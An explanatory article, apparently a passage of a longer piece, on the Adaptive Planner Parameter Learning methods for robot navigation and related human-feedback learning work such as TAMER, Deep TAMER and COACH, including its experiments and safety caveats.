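# Garrett Warnell and Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL) for robot navigation

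## How a navigation planner works and what APPL adjusts

Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL) is a family of methods that help mobile robots drive well in places their engineers did not prepare them for. A conventional navigation planner still drives the robot. This hand-designed program turns sensor readings and a goal into speed and steering commands, while a learned component changes the planner's settings as the surroundings change. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the US Army Research Laboratory published the work between 2020 and 2022. The four methods learn from a person's driving (APPLD), corrections (APPLI), or "good" and "bad" judgements (APPLE), or from trial and error in simulation (APPLR).

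Garrett Warnell co-authored all five APPL papers but is not the first author of any. According to UT Austin's profile page, *Garrett Warnell*, Warnell is a research scientist at the Army laboratory and a visiting researcher in the university's computer science department, and works on human-guided machine learning and robot navigation. The Army announced APPLD in August 2020 in the Army Research Laboratory's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans*. There Warnell said that soldiers in existing training facilities could improve autonomous vehicles "simply by operating their vehicles as normal". Warnell also claimed that the robot keeps the classical navigation system's optimality, explainability and safety, because APPLD tunes that system instead of replacing it.

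Tuning a planner normally takes an expert. Zheng's *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017), a standard manual, warns that someone who doesn't understand the concepts well may try values at random and waste a lot of time.

### From a map to a motion command

Most APPL experiments use move_base, the navigation package of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework for robot software. The global planner in move_base finds a rough route to the goal with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. The local planner decides, many times a second, how to move along that route without hitting anything. In these experiments, the local planner is the Dynamic Window Approach (DWA), which dates from 1997.

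The ROS Wiki's *dwa_local_planner* page sets out the DWA cycle. The program samples combinations of forward speed and turning speed. For each one it simulates the path the robot would follow if it held that command for a short time, 1.7 seconds by default. It discards every path that hits an obstacle, scores the others, sends the best command to the wheels and starts again. The score is a cost, so lower is better:

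cost = p × (distance from the end of the simulated path to the global route) + g × (distance from the end of the simulated path to the local goal) + o × (highest obstacle cost along the simulated path)

The local goal is a point a short distance ahead on the route. The obstacle cost comes from a costmap, a grid in which each cell holds a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. Obstacle cells have the highest number, and a process called inflation gives lower numbers to the cells around them.

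In *APPLD*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2020) picked eight settings for the learner to adjust. They left out settings that describe the hardware, such as acceleration limits, and those that don't affect driving style, such as how close to the goal counts as arrival. The table lists the robot maker's defaults beside the values APPLD learned for two parts of a test maze.

| Parameter | What it controls | Default | Narrow corridor | Open space |
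|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum forward speed (v) | Fastest forward command allowed, m/s | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.59 |
| Maximum turning speed (w) | Fastest turn allowed, rad/s | 1.57 | 1.34 | 0.89 |
| Forward samples (s) | Number of forward speeds tried | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Turning samples (t) | Number of turning speeds tried | 20 | 59 | 18 |
| Obstacle weight (o) | Cost of passing near obstacles | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
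| Path weight (p) | Cost of straying from the route | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Goal weight (g) | Cost of ending far from the local goal | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Inflation radius (i) | How far obstacle cost spreads, m | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

If the robot used the open-space settings in the corridor, a 1.7-second simulation at 1.59 m/s would trace a path 2.7 metres long. Between close walls, almost any curve of that length ends in a collision, so DWA would reject it. Slower candidates would remain, but with only 18 turning speeds, the robot might have none that fits. With the corridor settings, the longest path is about 43 centimetres and DWA tries 59 turning speeds, which makes about 470 combinations per cycle, compared with 120 by default. Simulating them takes computing time, and the robot halts if no command arrives within a quarter of a second. Xiao and colleagues explain the corridor settings'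 low speed as compensation for that load.

Using the corridor settings in open space is harmless but slow, at under a sixth of the speed. The same researchers also fitted a single compromise set of parameters to the whole maze, with a top speed of 1.55 m/s and three turning samples. It did worse than either specialized set, and the robot failed all ten of its corridor runs.

DWA is no longer the planner an engineer would choose first. Nav2's *Tuning Guide*, written for the navigation software of ROS 2, still covers a descendant called DWB but strongly recommends a newer controller, MPPI. At each step, MPPI improves on its previous best trajectory, whereas DWB assumes one constant command. MPPI also has weights to set, and specific behaviours may need retuning, according to the guide, so the problem APPL first addressed with DWA remains with MPPI.

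### The robot and the test courses

Most of the experiments use the Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled robot 0.508 metres long and 0.430 metres wide that steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. It can reach 2.0 m/s, four times what the default settings allow. A laser scanner on top measures distances to the surroundings, and the software flattens the result into a single horizontal scan.

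The simulated tests run on the Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) dataset. Perille, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, generated its 300 courses with a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to their neighbours. They filled 15 to 30 per cent of a 30-by-30 grid at random, then smoothed it over two to four rounds. In each round, a cell with five or more filled neighbours became an obstacle, and a cell with at most one became free. They discarded any grid that a Jackal-sized robot could not cross. To rank the courses by difficulty, they ran 3,000 simulated trials, half with DWA and half with another classical planner, and measured the time per metre of path, adding 30 seconds for a failure.

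The BARN dataset has remained in use. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024), an account of the third yearly competition built on it, describes the same 300 courses, each five metres square, and the same robot. The courses are cluttered and tight, but the obstacles are plain, stationary shapes on flat ground, so results on BARN are weak evidence of how well a robot would handle people, slopes or mud.

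### Choosing parameters as a decision problem

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *APPL*, put all four methods into one notation. The planner is a function G. It takes the robot's current state x (sensor readings, own motion, goal) and a parameter set θ, and returns a command a:

a = G(x; θ)

APPL treats G as a black box. The learner needs only to run the planner with a given θ and observe the output. It does not need derivatives or knowledge of what the entries of θ mean, so the approach can be applied to a different planner without a redesign.

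An engineer would choose one θ and leave it alone. An APPL agent chooses again at every step t. From its side, the physical world and the planner together make up the environment. The state it acts on is sₜ = (xₜ, θₜ₋₁), the planner's state plus the parameters used last. Its action is the new set θₜ. The planner then drives with θₜ, the environment moves on to sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a reward rₜ, for example for progress towards the goal. A parameter policy π is a rule that maps s to θ, and the aim is to find the π that maximises the expected value of

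r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum over future steps matters because a setting that gains ground now can bring the robot into the next gap too fast.

Only APPLR addresses the problem in this general form. APPLD and APPLI do not use θₜ₋₁, and they split the policy into two parts. A context predictor B identifies the kind of place the robot is in, and a lookup M returns the parameters stored for it, so θ = M(B(x)). Both methods fit those parameters by imitating a person, without a reward. Xiao and colleagues argue that close imitation approximates maximising the reward, which is true to the extent that the person drives well. APPLE replaces the reward with predicted human approval.

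### The alternative: learning the whole thing

The main alternative is end-to-end learning, in which a neural network replaces the planner and maps sensor readings directly to motion commands. *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (2020), a survey that Warnell co-wrote, found that most research on learning for navigation used this approach, although nobody had shown that it worked reliably in the real world. A third of the end-to-end systems could not drive to a user-specified goal. End-to-end systems also needed a lot of data and were hard to explain. One advantage, according to the survey, is that they have no separate hand-built modules, so mistakes cannot spread from one module to the next.

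The APPLR policy has three hidden layers of 512 units each, so, like an end-to-end network, it has hundreds of thousands of weights to learn. But it outputs eight parameter values that DWA uses to drive the robot, whereas an end-to-end network controls the robot's motion directly.

In 2021, Xu, Xiao and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy directly in *Machine Learning Methods for Local Motion Planning*, training both on BARN with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. After training on ten courses, the end-to-end policy cut about 25 seconds from DWA's time on those ten but failed catastrophically on new courses. Training on 250 courses narrowed the gap but did not close it. On a physical Jackal, the end-to-end policy completed all three runs on an easy course, one of three on a medium course and none on a hard one, while two parameter policies completed every run.

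Three runs per course is a small sample. The comparison may also slightly favour parameter learning, since the researchers reused nearly all of APPLR's training settings for the end-to-end policy. Still, the settings alone are unlikely to explain such a lopsided failure. The experiment doesn't show how the two approaches would compare in the long run, when a fixed planner may limit the benefit of more data.

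### How much safety carries over

Warnell's claim about safety recurs throughout the APPL papers, usually as a sentence saying that the robot inherits the planner's safety because only the parameters change. That argument also requires the safety property of G(x; θ) to hold at each step for every θ in the permitted range. The property then holds under any parameter policy, even a badly trained one, because the policy can only choose among those θ. If the property holds for only some of them, the policy can choose a θ for which it fails.

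DWA largely meets this condition because it discards paths that it predicts will hit something, even when changes to the speed limits, sample counts or cost weights alter which paths it considers and prefers. APPL also does not change several settings that matter for safety: the simulation time, the acceleration limits, and a buffer that requires the robot to be able to stop a set time before any collision.

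APPL tunes eight parameters, including the inflation radius, which the APPLD paper describes as the "physical safety margin" around obstacles. *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) lists seven parameter sets from which its robot chooses. The default set has an inflation radius of 0.30 metres, while two of the learned sets have radii of 0.02 and 0.01 metres.

According to the ROS Wiki's *Inflation Costmap Plugin* page, any cell closer to an obstacle than the robot's inscribed radius, the distance from its centre to its nearest side, gets a cost that means certain collision if the robot's centre is there. Beyond that distance, the cost decays exponentially until it stops at the inflation radius. The Jackal's inscribed radius is 0.215 metres, half its width, so the default inflation radius leaves a ring of about 8.5 centimetres in which driving is allowed but carries a cost. An inflation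 radius of 0.01 metres removes that ring and nearly all of the certain-collision zone, because the map stops marking cells one centimetre from the obstacle.

The effect of a smaller inflation radius depends on how the planner checks for collisions. A check that traces the robot's full outline still works because obstacle cells keep their own cost, but a check that treats the robot as a point does not, because it relies on inflation to account for the robot's width. According to Nav2, the global planners in the original ROS did not use the robot's outline. If the smaller radius reaches the global planner's map, the route can run through a gap narrower than the robot, and DWA will be unable to follow it.

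Newer software appears to treat such a value as a mistake. In a support-forum post, *Navigating narrow passages (~1.1-1.2m) with husarion-ugv-autonomy*, the owner of a different robot reports that its Nav2-based system will not start when the inflation radius is below the inscribed radius. APPLD had also learned such a value before the two APPLE sets, 0.19 metres for a stretch of curved walls. The imitation objective does not reward clearance, so the optimiser chooses whatever radius best reproduces the person's commands, which is often a larger one, as in the corridor and open-space columns of the table. A small radius can also be useful, since Wang and colleagues credit the 0.02-metre set with good driving in tight spaces.

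Tuning can also remove the protection of a low speed limit. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at the ROS Wiki's default deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a robot stops in 5 centimetres from 0.5 m/s and in 80 centimetres from 2.0 m/s. DWA simulates motion further ahead than that, which is enough for an obstacle already on the map, but the faster robot may not stop in time for a person who steps out from behind a box.

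The default planner also had collisions. In the APPLD corridor it failed eight runs out of ten, and the crashes came during recovery behaviours, the scripted turns and reversals that begin once the robot is stuck. A policy that keeps the robot from getting stuck may therefore be safer in practice, even with less clearance. Results from Xu and colleagues offer some support. Their parameter policies were trained with no penalty for collisions, yet had about as many "soft" collisions, moments with an obstacle within 0.3 metres, as untuned DWA. This is decent evidence about average behaviour among fixed obstacles, but it counts near approaches rather than contacts and doesn't guarantee safety.

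DWA's choice is optimal only in a limited sense: it picks the lowest-cost command among those it sampled, using a cost formula that the learner keeps changing. The system is still easier to explain than an end-to-end network, because an engineer can read off that the robot's speed was capped at 0.26 m/s and that the planner tried 44 turning speeds. The engineer can't read off why the policy chose those values, because a neural network made the choice. The values can also mislead when read one at a time. For example, the highest obstacle weight of the seven sets, 0.95, adds little caution because it belongs to the set with the 0.01-metre inflation radius. The weight multiplies the obstacle cost along a path, and with so little inflation that cost is close to zero right up to the obstacle's edge.

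## Learning parameters from human driving: demonstrations and interventions

Many people who could not choose a sensible obstacle weight for a planner can drive a robot well with a game controller. APPLD and APPLI use that skill. In APPLD the person drives the whole course once, while in APPLI they watch the robot drive itself and take over only where it does badly.

### Turning one drive into planner settings

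An APPLD recording contains the inputs the planner would have received at each moment, such as the laser scan and the goal, and the forward and turning speeds the person commanded. Xiao and colleagues split the recording into contexts with CHAMP, a changepoint detector, which finds when the pattern in a stream of data changes. In *CHAMP*, Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues designed the detector to need only to fit a model to each stretch of data, whereas several other Bayesian detectors must integrate over all possible values of the model's parameters.

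CHAMP used the average and spread of the laser distances and the person's commands, so a new context could begin where the walls closed in or where the person started to drive differently. CHAMP also infers the number of contexts, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

The next step is behaviour cloning, which here means finding the parameters that best reproduce the person's commands within one context. For context k, with its recorded states x and human commands a, the learned set is

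θₖ* = the θ that minimises the sum of ‖a − G(x; θ)‖ over the recording of context k

The double bars stand for a weighted squared difference. Xiao and colleagues gave forward and turning speed equal weight, so the error at a single moment is

(human forward speed − planner forward speed)² + (human turning speed − planner turning speed)²

To calculate it, they replayed the recorded sensor data to the planner with a trial θ. The planner issues commands less often than a game controller does, so the software pairs each human command with the planner's latest command from the past quarter of a second. If there is none, the software counts the planner's command as zero, because a real Jackal would halt. Parameters that require more simulation than the computer can finish in time therefore score badly, even without an explicit rule about computing load.

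Because the planner is a black box, the researchers used CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser that needs only a score for each candidate parameter set. It draws a batch of sets from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, moves and reshapes the distribution to favour the better ones, and repeats.

To build the context predictor, the researchers labelled every recorded moment with its context number and trained a small neural network to predict the label from the state. The person's commands helped define the contexts, but the robot has no such commands when it drives alone, so the predictor uses only sensor readings.

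The predicted context can flicker between time steps, so the robot takes a majority vote over the last p time steps and uses the parameters of the winning context. This prevents one odd scan from changing the settings, but it also adds a delay. After the robot enters a corridor, it keeps the old settings until enough recent predictions agree on the new context.

### The Jackal maze

The main test used a maze with four areas: curved walls, an obstacle field, a narrow corridor and an open space. One of the researchers, who had played video games but did not know the inner workings of DWA, followed the Jackal and drove it through the maze in 52 seconds. CHAMP found four contexts, as the team had expected. CMA-ES then ran for about eight hours on a laptop, using 16 parallel threads.

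Xiao and colleagues compared APPLD with the default parameters and the single compromise set. They ran each method ten times and counted a failed run as 60 seconds. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Area | Human (one run) | Default | Single compromise set | APPLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved walls | 12.1 | 30.2 | 55.1 (9 of 10 failed) | 9.4 |
| Obstacle field | 9.0 | 12.3 | 60.0 (all failed) | 7.7 |
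| Narrow corridor | 24.1 | 49.5 (8 of 10 failed) | 60.0 (all failed) | 19.1 |
| Open space | 7.3 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 7.2 |

APPLD finished every run and averaged 43 seconds for the whole maze. Its corridor settings halve the default speed limit and nearly triple the number of turning samples.

In the corridor, the default planner's eight failures, counted as 60 seconds each, contribute 48 seconds to its 49.5-second average. Its two successful runs therefore took only about 7.6 seconds each, more than twice as fast as APPLD. APPLD had a shorter average time in the corridor because it was more reliable and so incurred fewer penalties. Along the curved walls and in the open space, where the default planner had no failures, APPLD's runs were themselves faster.

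The experiment also shows that a low imitation error does not guarantee good driving. In the open space, the single set's error was 0.209, almost the same as APPLD's 0.207, yet the robot took twice as long with the single set. It drove quickly at first, but with only three turning samples it could not reach the goal precisely. In the corridor, the single set imitated the person better than the default did (0.057 against 0.095) but failed more often. One likely reason is that the researchers measured the error along the path the person drove, so it leaves out the unrecorded situations a robot meets when it drifts off that path.

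### How the robot beat its teacher

APPLD was faster than its demonstrator in all four areas, even though it learns by imitation. Xiao and colleagues point out that the demonstrator sometimes stopped and started or overshot. APPLD cannot copy each of these mistakes because it describes a whole stretch of driving with only eight parameters. Those parameters capture general habits, such as how fast to go and how much weight to give obstacles, and the planner works out the detailed steering from the current laser scan.

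The corridor times show roughly how large this effect is. The default planner crossed the corridor in about 7.6 seconds with a speed limit of 0.50 m/s, so the distance was at most 3.8 metres. The person therefore averaged no more than 0.16 m/s, well below APPLD's limit of 0.25 m/s, and a planner that stays close to that limit will finish first. In the open space, where there was less to steer around, the robot and the person took nearly the same time.

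The human times come from a single run, which also supplied the training data, while each APPLD time is an average of ten runs. The 2.7-second lead along the curved walls is large compared with the variation between APPLD's own runs, but a single run doesn't show how much the driver's times would have varied, and the driver might have been faster on a second attempt. The robot was also tested in the maze it had learned in, so these results don't show how well APPLD works in a new place.

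### A second robot with a single context

Xiao and colleagues repeated the procedure on the BWIBot, a robot on a Segway base that drives around a university building every day. Its planner, E-BAND, treats the route as an elastic band that obstacles push out of shape. The same researcher drove the robot along a hallway for 17 seconds, aiming for smooth, straight lines at a pace suited to an office.

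CHAMP found no changepoints, so the robot used a single context throughout. The optimiser took about two hours to fit five parameters. The imitation error was 0.067 with the learned parameters, 0.173 with the defaults, and 0.094 with the set in everyday use, which a group of roboticists had spent several days tuning by trial and error.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because APPLD minimised its distance from this particular drive, whereas they had tuned for straight driving in general and had never seen the recording. The researchers also judged the real robot's driving to be better, but they did not time it because speed was not the aim. The more useful result is that the method worked unchanged on a different planner. The evidence for switching between contexts comes only from the Jackal.

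### Correcting only what goes wrong

A full demonstration includes places where the robot already drove well, and APPLI leaves the robot's behavior there unchanged. Zizhao Wang was first author of the 2021 paper that introduced APPLI, according to the project's web page, *Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL)*, by Xiao, Warnell and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues give a longer account in the later APPL article.

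The robot starts with its default parameters while a person watches. The person makes a Type A intervention when the robot fails, such as when it is about to collide or cannot find a way forward, and a Type B intervention when it drives poorly, such as by crawling across an open space. In both cases the person drives the robot back to where the trouble began and then demonstrates a better way through. Each short drive becomes one context, so APPLI needs no changepoint detector. CMA-ES fits a parameter set to each context by minimizing the same imitation error as before, which takes under an hour per intervention.

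APPLI must also recognise places where no correction applies. APPLD's predictor always picks one of the contexts it knows, even in a place that resembles none of them. That could do real harm, since poor parameter adaptation can make a planner unsafe or overly conservative, according to *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey. APPLI trains its predictor with evidential deep learning, a technique that gives both a label c and a confidence u between 0 and 1. The rule at each time step is

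context = c if u is at least 0.8; otherwise, the default context

The researchers chose the 0.8 threshold by experiment. The majority vote then works as in APPLD, except that the default parameters are also a candidate.

### Results on physical courses

One of the researchers intervened four times on a physical obstacle course. The two Type A interventions came where DWA found no feasible motion and began to rotate and back up. The two Type B interventions addressed slow driving in a fairly open space and a jerky entry into a narrow corridor. For comparison, the same person also drove the parts that the default planner handled well, to complete a full demonstration. The robot learned from the full demonstration using an improved version of APPLD, with contexts that the researchers had separated by hand and APPLI's confidence check.

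Each method had five runs per course, and a robot that got stuck scored 200 seconds.

| Learned from | Training course (s) | Unseen course (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default parameters) | 134.0 | 109.2 |
| Type A interventions | 77.4 | 71.0 |
| Type A and Type B | 70.6 | 59.0 |
| Full demonstration | 78.0 | 62.0 |

Two Type A interventions alone eliminated every failure and produced most of the improvement. Type B interventions saved another 7 seconds on the training course and 12 on the unseen one. That difference is small compared with the improvement over the default, but times varied so little between runs that it is unlikely to be chance.

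The unseen course was a mild test because it contained similar contexts in a different order. It showed that the robot could still recognise familiar kinds of place. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *APPLV*, a later paper from Xiao's group, that APPL methods get worse in unseen environments, even ones qualitatively similar to the training environments. But they retested only APPLR, so their results don't show whether this is true of APPLI.

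### Results on the 300 BARN courses

In a harder test, the researchers used what the robot had learned on the physical course, without further training, on the 300 simulated BARN courses. They ran every version 12 times per course, with and without the confidence check. Without the check, the robot always used one of its learned parameter sets, never the default. The table shows the share of courses on which each version was significantly faster or slower than DWA with default parameters. At the researchers' significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 2.5 per cent in each column.

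| Learned from | Confidence check | Faster than default | Slower than default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | No | 10% | 50% |
| Type A | Yes | 6% | 4% |
| Types A and B | No | 47% | 5% |
| Types A and B | Yes | 44% | 3% |
| Full demonstration | No | 40% | 7% |
| Full demonstration | Yes | 33% | 7% |

With only Type A interventions and no check, the robot had two parameter sets, both learned in emergencies, and had to use one or the other everywhere. Its average time was 31 per cent longer than the default's. With the check, it was only 1 per cent faster than the default. Type A interventions had rescued the robot on the physical course, but on BARN nearly all the benefit came from adding Type B. A supervisor who stepped in only for obvious failures would have improved the robot's time very little there.

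The check did not help with the larger libraries. With both types of intervention, APPLI performed about equally with and without the check. With the full demonstration, adding the check made it significantly slower on 25 per cent of courses and faster on 10 per cent. The results support the claim that the confidence measure helps a robot whose library is too small for the environments it encounters, which is narrower than the researchers' claim that it helps APPLI generalise to new environments.

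The APPL article appears to swap two figures in one sentence, which reports that interventions of both types, with the check, cut the default's average time by 8 per cent and that the full demonstration cut it by 17 per cent. Elsewhere, the article ranks the interventions ahead of the full demonstration and puts their time 9.2 per cent lower. These statements agree only if the interventions saved about 17 per cent and the full demonstration about 8.

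### Why fewer corrections worked better

On BARN, the robot that learned from both types of intervention was significantly faster than the one that learned from the full demonstration on 31 per cent of courses and slower on 3 per cent, even though it had learned from less human driving. Both robots used the check.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the extra driving was worse than the default planner's. Where the planner already did well, the person was sometimes more cautious and drove more slowly. Behaviour cloning does not account for the person being the weaker driver there, so it learned slow parameters and used them wherever the surroundings looked similar. An intervention avoids this problem because the person only drives after judging that they can do better than the planner.

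In the BARN results, APPLI without the check beat both versions of the full demonstration even though it never used the default parameters. Returning to the defaults in easy places therefore probably doesn't explain APPLI's advantage. The additional contexts in the full demonstration seem to have hurt performance, either because their parameters were poor or because they gave the predictor more ways to choose wrongly. The experiment does not separate those two causes.

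The result depends on reasonably good default parameters, since a planner that drove badly everywhere would need constant correction. It also depends on the person intervening, who in this case was a member of the research team and knew what poor navigation looked like. Someone who mistook sensible caution for needless slowness could add a harmful context through a Type B intervention.

### Learning from experts who tune

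APPLD and APPLI infer parameters from driving because their teachers don't know which parameters are right. LE-Nav, the system Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning to Tune Like an Expert*, instead learns from recordings of human experts adjusting a planner's settings by hand on a robotic wheelchair. The training error measures the difference between the system's settings and the expert's, so there is no need to search for parameters that explain a person's driving. However, someone with tuning expertise has to supply the examples. Lu and colleagues also imitate settings instead of commands, but take them from an expert's hand-written rules and a trained APPLR policy.

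About every two seconds, LE-Nav uses a language model that can interpret images to rate the scene from its camera on five points: whether pedestrians are present, how dense they are, how close they are, which way they are moving, and how difficult the space is to drive through. A separate vision model helps with distance. A smaller generative network turns recent ratings into nine planner settings. The ratings can distinguish a person from a box, which is difficult with the flat laser scan the Jackal used. LE-Nav also changes the acceleration limits, which APPLD leaves fixed.

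Wang and colleagues trained it on 44 recordings for the TEB planner and 47 for DWA, and held back nine for each. On the held-back recordings, its settings differed from the expert's by about 4 to 9 per cent on average, depending on the planner and the language model. They call this human-level tuning, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two experts would differ on the same scene.

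The driving tests are more informative. The wheelchair drove three times through each of five scenarios, which included tight corridors and crowds. LE-Nav completed all 15 runs with TEB and 14 with DWA. DADWA, which uses reinforcement learning to adjust DWA's cost weights, completed nine. With fixed settings that experts had tuned for caution, each planner also completed all 15 runs, so adaptation was not necessary for reliability, but it did improve speed. The average times for the five scenarios add up to 177 seconds for LE-Nav with TEB and 230 for the cautious TEB settings.

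In a blind trial with ten groups of participants, wheelchair users and pedestrians also rated LE-Nav safer than DADWA. Wang and colleagues did not test any APPL method, so it is still unknown whether learning from an expert's settings works better than learning from an ordinary person's driving.

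## Learning parameters from good and bad judgements: from Deep TAMER to APPLE

APPLD and APPLI need a person to drive the robot. Some people can't do that, or don't want to risk a crash, but they can tell whether a robot is driving well. APPLE learns from those judgements alone. Its main idea comes from TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed at the University of Texas at Austin twelve years earlier.

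### How TAMER interprets a score

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people watch a program attempt a task and press one key for good behaviour and another for bad. From the key presses, the program learned a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the score the trainer would give to action a in state s. It then acted on the prediction:

a = the action that maximises Ĥ(s, a)

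The formula has no sum over future steps because, Knox and Stone argued, the trainer has already looked ahead. Someone who sees a robot speeding towards a narrow gap will disapprove before it gets stuck, so the score reflects the long-run consequences. The program can then learn by fitting a function to labelled examples. Repeated bad scores also push an action's predicted score below that of some alternative, so the program tries something new without a separate rule for exploring.

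Nine people trained programs to play Tetris. By the third game, these programs cleared about 66 lines per game, while four other learning methods had cleared five at most. After thousands of games, the best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, so human feedback sped up early learning but did not produce the best final play. Another 19 people trained programs on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The four without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

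People take time to react, and in Mountain Car the program chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds. TAMER therefore spread each score over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. It learned nothing from moments when the trainer gave no score, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention.

In 2013, Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled social robot, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. Nexi received only the distance and angle to an object that the trainer moved around, and it could turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. Knox, the only trainer, taught it five behaviours, such as approaching the object or stopping at a conversational distance from it, with about 5 to 27 minutes of active training for each.

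Nearly all the failed sessions came from a mismatch between what the trainer thought was happening and what the robot was registering. Nexi needed time to change speed, so a score meant for the motion the trainer saw could go to the wrong action. To prevent this, the researchers made each action last at least 1.5 seconds. The object also sometimes left the tracking cameras' range without the trainer noticing, so the researchers added an alarm.

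### What Deep TAMER added

The Tetris and Mountain Car programs used linear models of the trainer's scores, which work when someone has already reduced the state to a few useful features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a deep neural network instead, so that people could train a program whose only input was raw screen images. Warnell is the first author of this paper, unlike the APPL papers.

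The researchers tested Deep TAMER on the Atari game Bowling. Each state consisted of the two latest screens, or 51,200 numbers. Fifteen minutes of feedback is too little to learn to interpret images from scratch, so they first trained an encoder on screens from random play, without any human input. The encoder compressed each state to 100 numbers, and only a small network that took these numbers as input learned from the trainer's scores. Trainers gave a score about once every 25 time steps, but the program stored every score and retrained on the stored examples every ten steps.

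To handle delay, Deep TAMER weights the prediction error:

loss = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Here h is the trainer's score and w is the probability that the trainer meant it for that state and action. Warnell and colleagues gave equal weight to every time step between 0.2 and 4 seconds before the score, and no weight to any other. At 20 steps per second, one press therefore labels about 76 steps. Many of those labels must be wrong, but over hundreds of presses the behaviour the trainer cares about should recur more consistently than whatever happened around it.

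Nine people each practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods also failed, even with tens of millions of training steps, probably because Bowling gives points so rarely, whereas a human trainer can approve of a good throw at once.

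This is strong evidence that brief feedback can work where ordinary trial and error doesn't, though only for one game. Deep TAMER changed the network, the pre-training and the reuse of feedback together, so the comparison with TAMER doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### COACH and the trainer's shifting standards

TAMER and Deep TAMER both treat a score as a judgement of the behaviour itself, regardless of how well the learner was doing before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people's scores do depend on the learner's earlier performance. The researchers told online participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal, then asked them to train it. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds, but in the third, every participant saw it take the same mediocre route.

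Participants scored the first step of that route by how much it improved on the behaviour they had already watched. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average score was +9.8 from those who had watched the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched the alright dog, and −10.8 from those who had watched the good dog.

The researchers' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats a score as an estimate of the advantage:

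A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the long-run reward the learner can expect if it takes action a and then follows its current policy. V is the long-run reward it can expect from following its current policy from the start. A positive score makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Once a good action is habitual, its advantage, Q − V, is close to zero, so the trainer can stop praising it without causing the learner to unlearn it.

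With TAMER, a small reward can discourage the action it was meant to reinforce. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to stay still when it saw a ball. When they later gave it a single reward for staying, it drove off. This reward was smaller than the total TAMER had learned to predict, so its predicted score for staying fell below its score for moving.

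In the same study, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only three. The trainer was a member of the research team and used the teaching techniques COACH was designed for, which probably favoured COACH. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can behave suboptimally even when the trainer's scores are true advantages. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges under three kinds of feedback.

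### How APPLE chooses parameters

Wang and colleagues adopted TAMER's interpretation for APPLE. The robot's state x consists of 720 laser distances and the direction of the local goal. While the robot drives with parameter set θ, a person gives a score e, and a neural network F learns to predict that score from x and θ. Training looks for the network weights φ that fit all the feedback collected so far:

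φ* = the φ that minimises the average of ℓ(F(x, θ; φ), e)

The error ℓ is a squared difference if scores are continuous. If they come in levels, such as "good" and "bad", it is cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

The discrete version of APPLE then picks from a parameter library L:

θ = the set in L that maximises F(x, θ; φ*)

Unlike APPLI, which chooses parameters by matching the robot's surroundings to a known context, APPLE can reject a parameter set that seems to suit a place but makes the robot drive badly there.

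Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot approaches a narrow gap. The network predicts the probability of a "good" judgement as 0.35 for the default parameters, 0.80 for a slow set and 0.15 for a fast set, so APPLE chooses the slow set. The robot hesitates and the person presses "bad", which makes e = 0. For a "bad" judgement the loss is −ln(1 − F), or −ln 0.20 = 1.61. Suppose one training step lowers the prediction to 0.60 and the loss to 0.92. The slow set still ranks first, so the robot would choose it again. If a second "bad" pushed the slow set's prediction below 0.35, the robot would switch to the defaults.

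The continuous version has no library. A second network, with weights ψ, is a parameter policy π that proposes values anywhere within set ranges, such as a top speed between 0.2 and 2.0 m/s. Its training objective is

ψ* = the ψ that minimises the average of −F(x, θ; φ*) + α log π(θ | x; ψ)

where each θ is a proposal from the policy itself. The first term favours proposals with high predicted scores. The second is an entropy bonus: it penalises a policy that keeps proposing nearly the same values, so the policy continues to try alternatives during training. The number α balances the two terms and adjusts itself automatically, as in Soft Actor-Critic, the reinforcement learning algorithm from which APPLE borrows the bonus. The planner can remain a black box because F, which is a neural network, supplies the derivatives for training the policy.

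### What carried over from Deep TAMER

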